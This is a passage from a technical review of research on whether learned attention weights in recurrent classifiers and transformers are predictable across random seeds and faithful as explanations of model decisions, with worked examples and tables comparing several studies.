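The theory also assumes that the best place for attention is the position with the highest probe value. Snell and colleagues give a counterexample with three words and three possible outputs, the first of which is correct. The scores for the three outputs are:

| Word | Output 1 (correct) | Output 2 | Output 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
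| second | 0 | −10 | 5 | 0.007 |
| third | 0 | 5 | −10 | 0.007 |

Attending only to the first word gives the correct output a probability of 0.33. Splitting attention equally between the other two words averages their scores to 0 for the correct output and −2.5 for each wrong one, which raises the probability to 0.86. The best attention puts no weight on the first word, even though it has the highest probe value, because each of the other two rules out one of the wrong answers.

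This cannot happen with two labels, because the classifier's output then depends on a single weighted average, and putting all the weight on the position with the highest probe value always maximises the probability of the correct label. The counterexample does matter for translation. To test how serious it is there, Snell and colleagues used a variant of their Multi30k model for which they could compute the best possible attention weights. The position with the largest of these weights was among the top 5% of positions ranked by probe value 53% of the time.

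The attention layer sometimes cannot produce the best weights. Snell and colleagues trained a network to rearrange 40 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 60, according to one fixed random permutation. Word counts are as informative in this task as in plain copying, so the uniform copy's probe is the same for both. The network learned plain copying perfectly within 300 steps but failed to learn the fixed permutation in every run, apparently because the LSTM is biased toward attention that moves through a text in order. This is less of a concern for a text classifier, because its attention layer receives the same hidden states as its output layer and can pick out those with large token logits, though training isn't guaranteed to find the necessary parameters.

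### An earlier draft with different numbers

*Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* calls the probe "output relevance" and defines it as the log odds of the correct output. With two labels, this is ln(β / (1 − β)), which ranks positions in the same order as β. The datasets and the top-5% criterion are also essentially the same, so the results should be close to those in the published paper.

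| Dataset | Agreement, 2020 draft | Agreement, 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42 | 39 |
| Amazon | 49 | 52 |
| SST | 24 | 20 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36 | 65 |
| IMDb | 18 | 53 |
| Yelp | 58 | 18 |

Three figures are nearly the same in both versions, while the others differ by 29 to 40 points. The draft used only 400 test texts per dataset, but the resulting sampling error is at most 2.5 points, too small to explain these differences. The draft also trained its classifiers for 1,500 to 2,500 steps instead of 4,000, and took the attention weights from the step with the best test accuracy. Attention on Yelp may have moved away from the keywords later in training, but neither version tests this. The random seeds could also explain the differences, since both tables give a single figure per dataset without an error range.

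The published paper contains another sign of instability. When Snell and colleagues retrained all their models for the check with logistic regression, the agreement between the proxy and the uniform copy fell from 77% to 53% on Amazon. It changed by five points or less on the other five datasets.

The results for the frozen network, by contrast, are the same in both versions to the percentage point, although the normal classifiers differ. Snell and colleagues probably carried these results over from the draft. If so, the control and the agreement figures beside it come from different sets of models, and only the large gaps between them deserve much trust.

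Agreement is above chance on all six datasets in both the draft and the published version, but the order of the datasets differs. In the draft, agreement on the four datasets with a known contribution from attention is 18% on IMDb, 24% on SST, 36% on 20 Newsgroups and 42% on AG News. It rises as the contribution of attention falls, which would fit the opposite of the claimed link. The published figures show no such order, so this is probably a coincidence.

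Neither version directly states how predictable attention is where it matters little. The draft notes that researchers can train accurate classifiers to attend to irrelevant words, and asks why ordinary training still favours important ones. It also says there is no general way to predict exactly where output relevance will rise fastest under uniform attention. It comes closest to the question when it sets a ceiling for all predictions of attention, which is the agreement between two normal classifiers with different seeds. According to the draft, this agreement should approach 100% if attention weights are "relatively stable across training", but it gives no ceiling for any of the six datasets. Snell and colleagues later left out a seventh dataset, of spam messages, because its attention varied so much from seed to seed.

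## Whether retrained classifiers attend to the same words

The most direct way to test whether attention weights are arbitrary is to retrain the classifier, changing only the random seed, and compare the weights from each run on the same test texts. Four groups did this with recurrent or convolutional classifiers between 2019 and 2022. They reached different conclusions, partly because they measured agreement in different ways.

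### Measuring agreement between runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter used JSD. If α₁ and α₂ are the weights of two runs on the same text and ᾱ is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ α₁ log(α₁/ᾱ) + ½ Σ α₂ log(α₂/ᾱ)

where both sums run over all positions. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, used relative entropy, which compares the two runs without the average:

H = Σ α₁ log(α₁/α₂)

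They also took the 20% of words with the most attention in each run and computed the Jaccard distance between the two sets, A and B. This distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, so it is 0% if the sets are identical and 100% if they share no words.

Three invented pairs of runs on a four-word text show what the first two measures leave out.

| First run | Second run | JSD | Relative entropy | Same top word |
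|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.01 | no |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.44 | no |
| 0.73, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.43 | yes |

In the first pair, the second run exactly reverses the ranking, but JSD is almost zero because both runs are nearly uniform. The other two pairs have the same JSD, although in one the runs give the most attention to different words, and in the other they give it to the same word in different amounts. Neither a low nor a moderate JSD therefore shows whether two heat maps highlight the same word.

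Relative entropy also depends on text length. If the first run puts nearly all its attention on one word and the second spreads its attention evenly over L words, relative entropy is about log L. That is 2.9 for a 19-word SST sentence and 7.5 for a 1,858-word Diabetes summary, while JSD is 0.59 and 0.69 respectively.

The Jaccard distance depends only on which words are in the top sets, so it treats a tiny difference in rank like a large one. Madhyastha and Jain restricted it to the top words because most of the remaining weights are close to zero. But the top 20% of a Diabetes summary is about 372 words, and if a few words hold most of the attention, nearly all of those 372 have negligible weights too.

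None of these measures accounts for how close the attended words are to each other. If one run puts all its attention on "brilliant" and another puts all of it on the next word, JSD is at its maximum, even though an LSTM's hidden state at the next word may contain much the same information.

### Eight runs of the standard classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the standard LSTM classifier eight times with different random seeds and compared the resulting attention weights with those of a base model. They plotted the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for each test text, grouped by label and by the size of the largest attention weight.

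They found the SST weights "surprisingly robust to random seed change", but described the Diabetes weights for negative summaries as "relatively arbitrary". If weights were less predictable where attention has less effect on decisions, the opposite would be expected, since attention adds less than 0.01 to the F1 score on SST and more on Diabetes than on any other task.

The SST result would mean little if the weights were nearly uniform in every run, but another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments rules this out. When they trained SST classifiers to attend differently from the base model, the average JSD from the base model's weights reached 0.65. If the base model's weights were uniform, the JSD on a 19-word sentence could not exceed 0.59. The base model's weights must therefore be clearly uneven, with some words getting far less than an equal share.

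In one setting of the same experiment, the new models only had to reproduce the base model's predicted probabilities, and nothing pushed their attention weights towards or away from the originals. The average JSD between their attention weights and the base model's was 0.043 on IMDb, 0.056 on Anemia, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on Diabetes. This is not quite a seed test, because these models learned from another model's outputs instead of the labels. The order of the datasets is also uncertain, since the SST figure fell to 0.042 with a very slight push away from the base model, which can only be chance variation. Still, Diabetes is again the least stable, and all four averages are far below the maximum of 0.693.

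The eight-seed test leaves out the two datasets that matter most for the claimed link, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had already dropped. SST is the only remaining dataset on which attention contributes almost nothing.

### Negative hospital summaries

The weights probably vary so much on negative Diabetes summaries because no particular word shows that a summary is negative. A positive summary may mention insulin or the diagnosis itself, and every run can learn that such words matter. A summary is negative because these words are missing.

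Suppose all the token logits in a negative summary lie between −2.2 and −1.8. The predicted probability of diabetes is then between 0.10 and 0.14, whatever the attention weights are. Because the token logits are so similar, the attention logits receive almost no gradient, and the summary hardly trains the attention layer. The attention weights on this summary therefore depend on what the layer has learned from other summaries and on what remains of its starting values.

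The claimed link therefore holds better within the Diabetes dataset than across datasets. In Jain and Wallace's shuffling test, only the positive summaries depended heavily on the weights, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter report arbitrary weights for the negative ones. Attention is useful to this classifier overall, but it is unstable on the texts where it has less effect. Measuring attention's contribution over the whole dataset hides this, and so does averaging JSD, because 80% of the test summaries are negative.

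The Diabetes weights are also informative despite their instability. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the LSTM's weights on the simpler network that processes each word without its context. That network's F1 score was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, up from 0.699 with the weights it had learned itself. Weights that were arbitrary on every summary could not have helped a different network this much.

### Ten runs, and the figure of 40 to 60%

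Madhyastha and Jain tested more datasets and a second kind of encoder. They used SST, IMDb, AG News, Diabetes, Anemia, the inference dataset SNLI, and a set of tweets about adverse drug reactions. They trained ten bidirectional LSTMs and ten convolutional networks on each dataset. In the convolutional networks, a hidden state covers at most seven neighbouring words. They repeated the experiment with 100 seeds on SST, AG News and IMDb and saw similar patterns.

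Their conclusion is much more pessimistic than Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark about SST. They illustrate it with two convolutional sentiment classifiers that both label a text correctly and with high confidence but attend to completely different words. They write that, on average, 40 to 60% of the most important units differ between seeds.

The percentage is probably a Jaccard distance, since that is the paper's only measure of overlap. A distance of 40% means that two runs share 75% of their top words, and a distance of 60% means that they share 57%. Two random selections of 20% of the words would share only 20% of their picks, a distance of about 89%. In a 19-word sentence, where the top 20% is about four words, replacing one word gives a distance of 40% and replacing two gives 67%. If the figure is a Jaccard distance, two runs typically agree on more than half of their top words. That is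 too little for someone who wants a single explanation of a prediction, but much more than chance would produce.

The datasets follow the same order as in the eight-seed test. Madhyastha and Jain place SST at the low end of relative entropy and Diabetes at the high end, so AG News must lie between them. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the smallest benefit from attention on AG News, so if weights were unstable when attention contributes little, AG News should have been near the high end.

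Text length explains part of the order, since relative entropy can reach higher values in long texts. Length can't explain all of it, because the Anemia summaries are longer than the Diabetes ones. The two tasks also differ in that every patient in the Anemia task has one of two kinds of anemia, so a summary with either label can contain words that indicate that label.

Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in word ratings based on gradients and in those from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single text. If these ratings change with the seed as attention does, some of the variation in attention probably reflects differences in how the trained networks use the words. Two runs can then have different attention weights even when each run's weights are a good guide to its own decisions.

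Their results also give error ranges for the comparison with uniform weights. Across ten LSTMs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.1 percentage points on SST, 1.3 on IMDb and 0.3 on AG News. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 times as large. The gains Wiegreffe and Pinter found from attention, 0.9 points of F1 on SST and 0.4 on AG News, are therefore no larger than the difference one would expect between two seeds.

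### Averaging the network's parameters

Madhyastha and Jain then tried to make the runs agree. Their method keeps a running average of all the network's parameters, updated after every batch of training texts. At the end of each pass through the training data, the average replaces the current parameters and training continues from there. In a second version, the average includes the parameters after a batch only if that batch changed them more than recent batches did on average.

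For the convolutional networks, averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average and by 89% on Diabetes. Mean accuracy changed little on most datasets but fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on Diabetes. In one comparison, the relative entropy between the attention weights of different runs fell by about 60%.

Part of that fall could come from flatter weights. The method repeatedly pulls the network back towards earlier parameters, and attention starts out nearly uniform, so averaged networks may simply have moved less far from it. As the four-word example shows, flat weights look stable however they rank the words. But the Jaccard distance also improved, and flattening alone would not change which words are at the top. Some of the disagreement between ordinary runs therefore seems to be noise from individual training steps, added to a ranking the runs share. In transformers, *Quantifying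 LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) similarly reports that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, makes attention more stable across seeds.

### Limits on the agreement between two runs

Snell and colleagues used a second normal run as a benchmark for their lexical probe, and its results also put limits on how well two runs agree. If the second run overtook a given agreement percentage, the two runs agreed more than that at least once. For some percentages, the table gives the final accuracy with an asterisk, apparently because the second run never exceeded them, so those percentages are upper limits on the agreement between the two runs.

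As before, two runs agree if the position with the most attention in one is among the top 5% in the other. The last column gives the limits for Kendall's τ.

| Dataset | Median length | Agreement between runs, % | τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 181 | above 81 | above 0.33 |
| Yelp | 74 | above 75 | above 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 183 | above 65 | above 0.22 |
| Amazon | 71 | 62 to 77 | above 0.35 |
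| AG News | 40 | 48 to 55 | above 0.36 |
| SST | 16 | 25 to 34 | 0.15 to 0.31 |

Chance agreement is between 5% and 8%. The measured agreement rates come from a single pair of runs per dataset, at the checkpoint where the match was best, so they may be somewhat high. But they cover the two news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter left out. On 20 Newsgroups, attention adds almost nothing to the F1 score, but the two runs agree in more than 65% of texts. This is strong evidence against the strict claim that weights are unpredictable whenever attention contributes little.

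There is some evidence that agreement is higher where attention helps more. Among the datasets where attention's contribution is known, agreement is highest on IMDb, where attention helps most, and lower on AG News, where it helps least. SST doesn't fit, because attention contributes slightly more there than on either news dataset but agreement is lowest. Text length could also explain the whole pattern, because the top-5% rule is stricter for short texts.

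A second run found the most attended position in more than 75% of Yelp reviews, whereas the earlier probe of a copy trained with uniform attention found it in only 18%. The probe's low figure therefore doesn't mean that attention on Yelp is arbitrary. Attention there is quite repeatable across seeds, but it doesn't mainly follow the evidence that the probe measures.

On SST, the copy's 20% looks better in this light, since even a second normal run reached at most 34%.

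### The spam messages

The clearest case of unstable attention is the spam dataset that Snell and colleagues left out of their main results. The classifier sorts text messages into spam and legitimate ones, and its attention weights "did not correlate much" between any two random seeds.

Snell and colleagues call the dataset an outlier because it has the shortest texts (a median of 13 words), the smallest vocabulary (4,691 different words) and the smallest training set (3,500 messages). The training set is not actually the smallest, because they list only 1,197 training texts for 20 Newsgroups. Two runs agree well on 20 Newsgroups, so a small training set alone can't explain why the dataset is an outlier.

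The amount of training text is a more likely explanation. Multiplying the number of training texts by their median length gives roughly 46,000 words for the spam data, 82,000 for SST and 219,000 for 20 Newsgroups. If attention follows the association between words and labels, agreement should depend on how often each word appears in training, and few words appear often in the spam data. SST has the second-smallest amount of text and the second-lowest agreement.

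Other explanations are possible. A spam message may contain several equally good signs of spam, in which case the data wouldn't determine which one gets the most attention. A legitimate message, like a negative Diabetes summary, may contain no word that identifies its class. Without a uniform baseline for this dataset, we can't tell whether it supports the claimed link.

Snell and colleagues excluded the dataset partly because its results were unusual, so the remaining six probably make attention look more predictable than it is in general.

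### A stabilised form of attention

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, treat instability as a defect and try to remove it. SEAT stands for "stable and explainable attention". The method starts from a classifier with ordinary attention and looks for replacement weights that make the sum of three quantities small:

- the difference between the predictions with the replacement weights and with the ordinary ones;
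- the difference between the two sets of weights on the most attended words, seven from each set;
- the largest change in the prediction that a small disturbance of the replacement weights can cause.

To test seed stability, Hu and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers from different seeds, chose one as the base, and plotted JSD from it in the same way as Wiegreffe and Pinter. With ordinary attention, the distributions for SST and a Twitter hate speech dataset had heavy tails because JSD was large for some texts. With SEAT, the distributions for these two datasets and for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews were narrower and closer to zero.

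It is unclear why SEAT would reduce the effect of changing the seed. Its second quantity ties the replacement weights to ordinary attention, and on SST and Rotten Tomatoes the two share 93% of their top seven words. If each seed's replacement weights follow that seed's own ordinary attention, two SEAT runs could share at most about one more of the top seven words than two ordinary runs do. A larger gain would require all the seeds to follow the same ordinary model, and the agreement would then come from that shared model. SEAT may also make the sizes of the weights more alike without changing the top words, which would lower JSD. In either case, the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training determines the weights.

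### Why the verdicts on SST differ

SST appears in all four studies. Wiegreffe and Pinter call its attention weights robust, and Madhyastha and Jain put it at the stable end of their range. But it has the lowest agreement of the six datasets in Snell and colleagues' results, and Hu and colleagues use it as an example of instability.

The choice of measure can explain much of this. In a 19-word sentence, for example, one run might give three words weights of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 and every other word 0.01, while a second run swaps the 0.30 and the 0.26. The JSD is 0.001, and the two heat maps would look almost the same. But the most attended word is different, so the top-5% rule finds no overlap between the runs. If many SST sentences are like this, runs can give the most weight to the same few words but rank those words differently. This would also fit the theory, since the labels determine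 which words are informative but not how attention is divided between equally informative ones.

The two studies that used JSD on SST still describe the results differently. The results may be compatible, because JSD can be near zero for most sentences and large for a minority, and one study looked mainly at the majority while the other looked mainly at the minority. The studies also used different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a bidirectional LSTM, and Hu and colleagues used a simpler recurrent network.

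The encoder seems to make a difference. Madhyastha and Jain found attention somewhat less stable in LSTMs than in convolutional networks. One possible reason is that an LSTM can carry evidence from a word far along the text, and may carry it to different places in different runs. Serrano and Smith's erasures showed that attention also has more influence with a convolutional encoder. So the encoder whose attention has more influence also has more stable attention, as the claimed tendency would predict. But how far each encoder spreads the evidence could explain both differences, without low influence itself making the weights unstable.

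## Whether the pattern holds in transformers

The recurrent classifiers have one attention weight per word and an output layer directly after the weighted sum. Transformers are more complex. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, has 12 layers in its standard size, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight α_ij for every pair of positions i and j, and the weights from any one position sum to 1. A text of 100 tokens therefore has 1.44 million attention weights.

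A head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention logit a_ij is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a constant. Softmax turns these logits into weights α_ij, and the head's output at position i is Σ_j α_ij v_j, where v_j is the value vector at position j.

Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Later layers therefore still receive what earlier layers added, even if one head's attention weights change.

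Researchers usually measure a whole head's contribution by setting its output to zero and recording how much worse the model gets. This removes the information the head passes on as well as its choice of positions. A head could matter by this measure even if uniform weights would work equally well, so the results are not directly comparable with those for uniform baselines.

### Different weights with the same output

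Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that a head's output often does not determine its attention weights. Take one position in a text of L tokens, with value vectors of d entries. Adding a change δ_j to each weight leaves the output the same and keeps the sum at 1 if

Σ δ_j v_j = 0 and Σ δ_j = 0

These are d + 1 equations in L unknowns, so they have non-zero solutions whenever L is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are always above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of any solution keeps them all positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output.

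In BERT, d is 64, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves at least 114 independent directions in which the weights could change, while the average SST sentence has 19 tokens, which generally leaves none.

The invented text "a truly moving film" shows how limited this freedom can be. Its output depends on one number per word, the token logit, so d is 1 and four words are enough for different attention weights to give the same output. For example, taking 0.06 of the attention from "film" and giving 0.03 each to "a" and "truly" leaves the weighted sum at 2.12. Infinitely many sets of weights have that sum, but they all give "moving" between 0.56 and 0.69, so it always gets the most attention.

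Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to substituted weights in recurrent classifiers. If a head's keys have 64 entries, its matrix of attention logits has a rank of at most 64 (the rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others).

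Bhardwaj and colleagues took IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each. Every alternative required a logit matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. But they built the alternatives at random, and random matrices nearly always have full rank, so the experiment does not rule out rarer alternatives that the head could compute. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but still not always unique.

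### Attention with no effect on the output

Brunner and colleagues also split attention weights into a part that affects the head's output, which they call "effective attention", and a part that does not. They compute effective attention by removing the component of the weights that lies along directions δ with Σ δ_j v_j = 0. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer.

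In BERT, average attention to the separator markers between input segments has a pronounced peak in the middle layers, and attention to punctuation has a sharp peak between layers 10 and 12. Both peaks disappear in effective attention. The weights behind them have almost no influence on the output of their heads, yet they are regular enough to stand out in an average over many texts. This is evidence against the claimed link, although it comes from one pretrained model and shows regularity across texts, not across training runs.

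Effective attention can include negative weights, which are hard to interpret as shares of attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, therefore propose a different projection that keeps the sum at 1. Its weights can also be negative, although they claim to prove otherwise. In the four-word text, if "moving" has a weight of 0.97 and the other words have 0.01 each, their projection gives "a" a weight of −0.12.

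### Recovering weights and predicting them

The identifiability argument is about whether attention weights can be recovered from a finished model's output. Even when that is impossible, it can be easy to predict them from the training data and training procedure.

Brunner and colleagues compare attention to a linear model, y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂, fitted to a single observation. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 5, every pair with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fits perfectly, so the data do not determine β₁ and β₂. But gradient descent on the squared error only moves the pair in the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2). Starting from (0.1, 0), it ends at (1.08, 1.96). Someone who knows that training starts near zero can therefore closely predict which of these pairs it will reach.

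Attention weights are similar in that a change δ that leaves the output the same also leaves the loss the same, so training on a single text doesn't push the weights in that direction. This repeats the earlier argument about a loss that doesn't change, and it has the same limits. All texts share the parameters that produce the queries and keys, so training on other texts can still move the weights, and a direction that has no effect at the end of training may have had one earlier. Experiments with retrained models are needed to show whether these influences are enough to make the weights predictable.

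### Language models trained from different seeds

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley, Suresh and Bzdok, February 2026) is the largest such experiment on individual heads. It concerns language models, which predict the next token of a text, rather than classifiers. Bali and colleagues trained small GPT-like models in 26 configurations, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. They trained each configuration from 50 random seeds, except the two with 12 layers, which they trained from 5 each.

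Heads have no fixed identity across runs, because the third head of a layer in one run may do what the seventh does in another. The study therefore measures the stability of a head in four steps:

1. Give 100 prompts to the model and to a second run of the same configuration.
2. Compare the head's attention matrix with that of every head in the same layer of the second run, using cosine similarity, and average over the prompts.
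3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Average this score over all the other runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models generally, the least stable layer was near the middle or somewhat later, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem. The weights (0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10) have a cosine similarity of 0.62, although they give the most weight to different words. Two nearly uniform sets of weights can have opposite rankings and a similarity of 0.99. Choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates also raises the score.

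Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because of how the models are built. Each position in a GPT-like model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, and agreement on the first row of the attention matrix is guaranteed. The first few rows make up most of the matrix for a five-token prompt but little of it for a long one.

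Weight decay made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all attention-only models, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. The optimiser can therefore change how stable attention is in the same architecture, with little effect on performance. Layers with larger query parameters also tended to be less stable, which fits this result. As with Madhyastha and Jain's parameter averaging, some of the gain in stability may come from flatter attention, since smaller queries produce smaller logits.

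### Unstable heads and their influence

Bali and colleagues also set each head's output to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Within each layer, they correlated this change with the head's stability. The correlation tended to fall with depth, and in deeper layers the unstable heads became more influential than the other heads in the same layer. If heads with little influence had unpredictable weights, the correlation should have been positive.

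This is weak evidence against the claimed link. The researchers call the correlations "small and somewhat noisy". A layer of eight heads gives only eight data points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in size to stand out clearly from chance.

Redundancy among heads could also produce the result. In the middle layers, heads were both less stable and less similar to one another. If a layer contains several similar heads, each is easy to match closely with a head in another run, and removing one has little effect because the others do the same thing. A head without duplicates would be harder to match, and removing it would have a larger effect. Stability and influence would then be negatively related even if neither affected the other.

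The study found the residual stream more stable across runs than the heads, which may explain how runs with different attention produce similar predictions. However, it measured the residual stream with a similarity index that ignores rotations of the vectors, so the scores for the residual stream and the heads are not on the same scale.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion for 25 BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The study used a neural network to learn a reversible mapping between the vectors of two models. It found that attention weights were more similar across seeds than the vectors were, and that shallow layers were more similar than deep ones. The two studies used different types of model and different methods, so it is unclear whether attention or the vectors are generally more stable.

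*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in several Pythia language models, each trained from several seeds. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps across seeds and models, but their location in the network varied considerably between seeds and even more between models. One could therefore predict that a model would acquire such a head, and roughly when, without knowing which head it would be.

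### Attention added up over all heads

The most recent evidence does not require matching heads. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) computed the total attention each token in a text receives. They averaged each head's weights over all the attending positions, multiplied that average by the size of the vector the head passes on from the token, and summed the results across heads.

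They did this on 850 documents for 67 language models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, from different developers and with different architectures. They first removed the average effect of position so that a shared preference for certain positions would not inflate the agreement. The rank correlation between one model's totals and the consensus of the others averaged 0.87, compared with 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. Other models' totals therefore predict fairly well which tokens a language model will attend to most overall.

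Maiorca and colleagues attribute the agreement to how much each token influences the model's predictions. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention a token received correlated at 0.64 with how strongly the predictions responded to small changes in that token's embedding. They also prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-token predictions must respond similarly to such changes.

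They even found the pattern in language models without attention. The tokens that most influenced predictions in Mamba and RWKV-4 models matched the tokens that received the most attention in transformers, about as closely as the most influential tokens in a transformer did. This resembles Snell and colleagues' result that a classifier trained with uniform attention weights can predict the attention of a normal one. In both cases, much of what determines attention is available to a network that never learned attention.

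These totals are predictable in models where attention is important, and they track influence on the output, so the result leaves open whether weights with little influence are also predictable. It does show that attention as a whole can be predictable even when single heads are unstable.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Researchers usually turn a transformer into a text classifier by fine-tuning, which means adding a new output layer to a pretrained language model and continuing to train it on labelled texts. The seed controls the starting values of the new layer, the order of the texts, and which units are randomly switched off during training. The attention layers start from the same pretrained values in every run.

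*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that BERT models fine-tuned from random values consistently scored lower than those fine-tuned from pretrained ones. If two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model had similar attention weights, part of the similarity could therefore come from that model rather than from the labelled texts.

The studies with the most seeds did not compare attention weights directly. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with 200 seeds to distinguish opinion articles from news, using 8,000 training texts. They explained the classifiers' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores back through the network from the output to the words. They call these scores "attention", but they depend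 on the rest of the network as well as on the attention weights. In the simple recurrent classifier, the comparable quantity would be α × γ, which can change between runs even if every α stays the same.

Test accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues selected groups of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly and compared the scores for two short news texts on which the models agreed. Across all 200 models, the correlation between scores from different seeds was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Among the 50 most accurate models, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.47, respectively. For one article, two seeds produced maps that highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while a third highlighted political actors such as the government and the European Union.

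Two texts are too few to say how unstable the scores are in general, and other results show more stable scores. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compared relevance scores from two initialisations of fine-tuned BERT classifiers and found that changing the initialisation had only a limited effect on the scores, though the effect was larger in longer sentences.

In a follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) suggest why results differ so much. They again fine-tuned 200 models per task and measured relevance scores, not attention weights. Their stability measure is the correlation between one model's scores and the average scores of the others. This gives higher values than comparing models in pairs, because averaging reduces noise. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the measure would be about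 0.7.

In the simplest task, each ten-word English sentence contained either "John" or "James", which determined its label. The scores were almost perfectly stable and highlighted the name. Shuffling the words made them slightly less stable. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models could still learn the task perfectly.

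This matches the pattern in the recurrent Diabetes classifier, whose attention was most arbitrary on negative summaries, where no particular word indicates the label. Finding similar patterns in one network's raw attention and in another kind of network's relevance scores makes it more likely that they come from the data. Loncour and colleagues found even larger differences between two real tasks. Scores were more stable for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than news from opinion, probably because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

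To test the claimed link in transformer classifiers, researchers would need to compare raw attention weights across seeds and measure how much those weights affect decisions. The text classification tasks seem suitable. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' single-layer transformers, accuracy on IMDb was 88.4% when queries and keys had only one entry and 80.3% when they had the usual 64, so the task apparently needs little flexibility in attention. But Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare weights across runs, and the seed studies of fine-tuned classifiers did not replace the learned weights with uniform ones.

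## What this means for attention as an explanation

A heat map of attention weights can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (reflecting how the model reached its output). If the map highlights "brilliant" in a positive review, readers will accept it because they would have picked the same word. A faithful explanation can look absurd, for instance if the model relies on punctuation.

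Predictable weights are often plausible as explanations. If attention weights follow the association between words and labels in the training texts, they will tend to be highest for words that people also associate with the label. This can happen even if the weights have no effect on the decision. The 2019 dispute was mainly about faithfulness rather than plausibility.

### Different weights with the same output

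According to Jain and Wallace, faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different output. The weights in LSTM classifiers did not consistently meet either requirement.

For the first requirement, Jain and Wallace used gradients to measure how strongly the output responds to each word. On the six standard tasks, the average Kendall's τ between these gradients and the attention weights ranged from 0.08 for the baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups to 0.47 for the negative Diabetes summaries. In a network that processes each word without its neighbours, the average ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker correlation. Each of its hidden states mixes information from many words, but a heat map shows the weight on that mixture as if it belonged to one word.

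To test the second requirement, they searched for what they call adversarial attention weights, one text at a time. The search changed only the weights, keeping the trained hidden states and output layer fixed. It maximised the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights, with a heavy penalty if the predicted probability moved by more than 0.01. For many texts it found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69, sometimes even where one word had originally held most of the attention. The main exception was positive Diabetes summaries, although very different weights were easy to find for the negative ones.

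One of the texts was the negative film review with a p of 0.01 and a heat map that highlighted "waste". The search found other weights that highlighted "was" and left p at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so citing either as the explanation is misleading.

The formula for the standard classifier helps explain this result. A p of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6, and the search could accept any sum below −3.9, where p is 0.02. Any position with a token logit below −3.9 could therefore receive all the attention. The hidden state at "was" may well have had such a token logit, since an LSTM can carry evidence there from the rest of the review. By contrast, the invented text "a truly moving film" has only one strongly positive word. Keeping its p within 0.01 of 0.89 requires a weight between 0.51 and 0.72 on "moving",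 so no search could give another word the largest weight.

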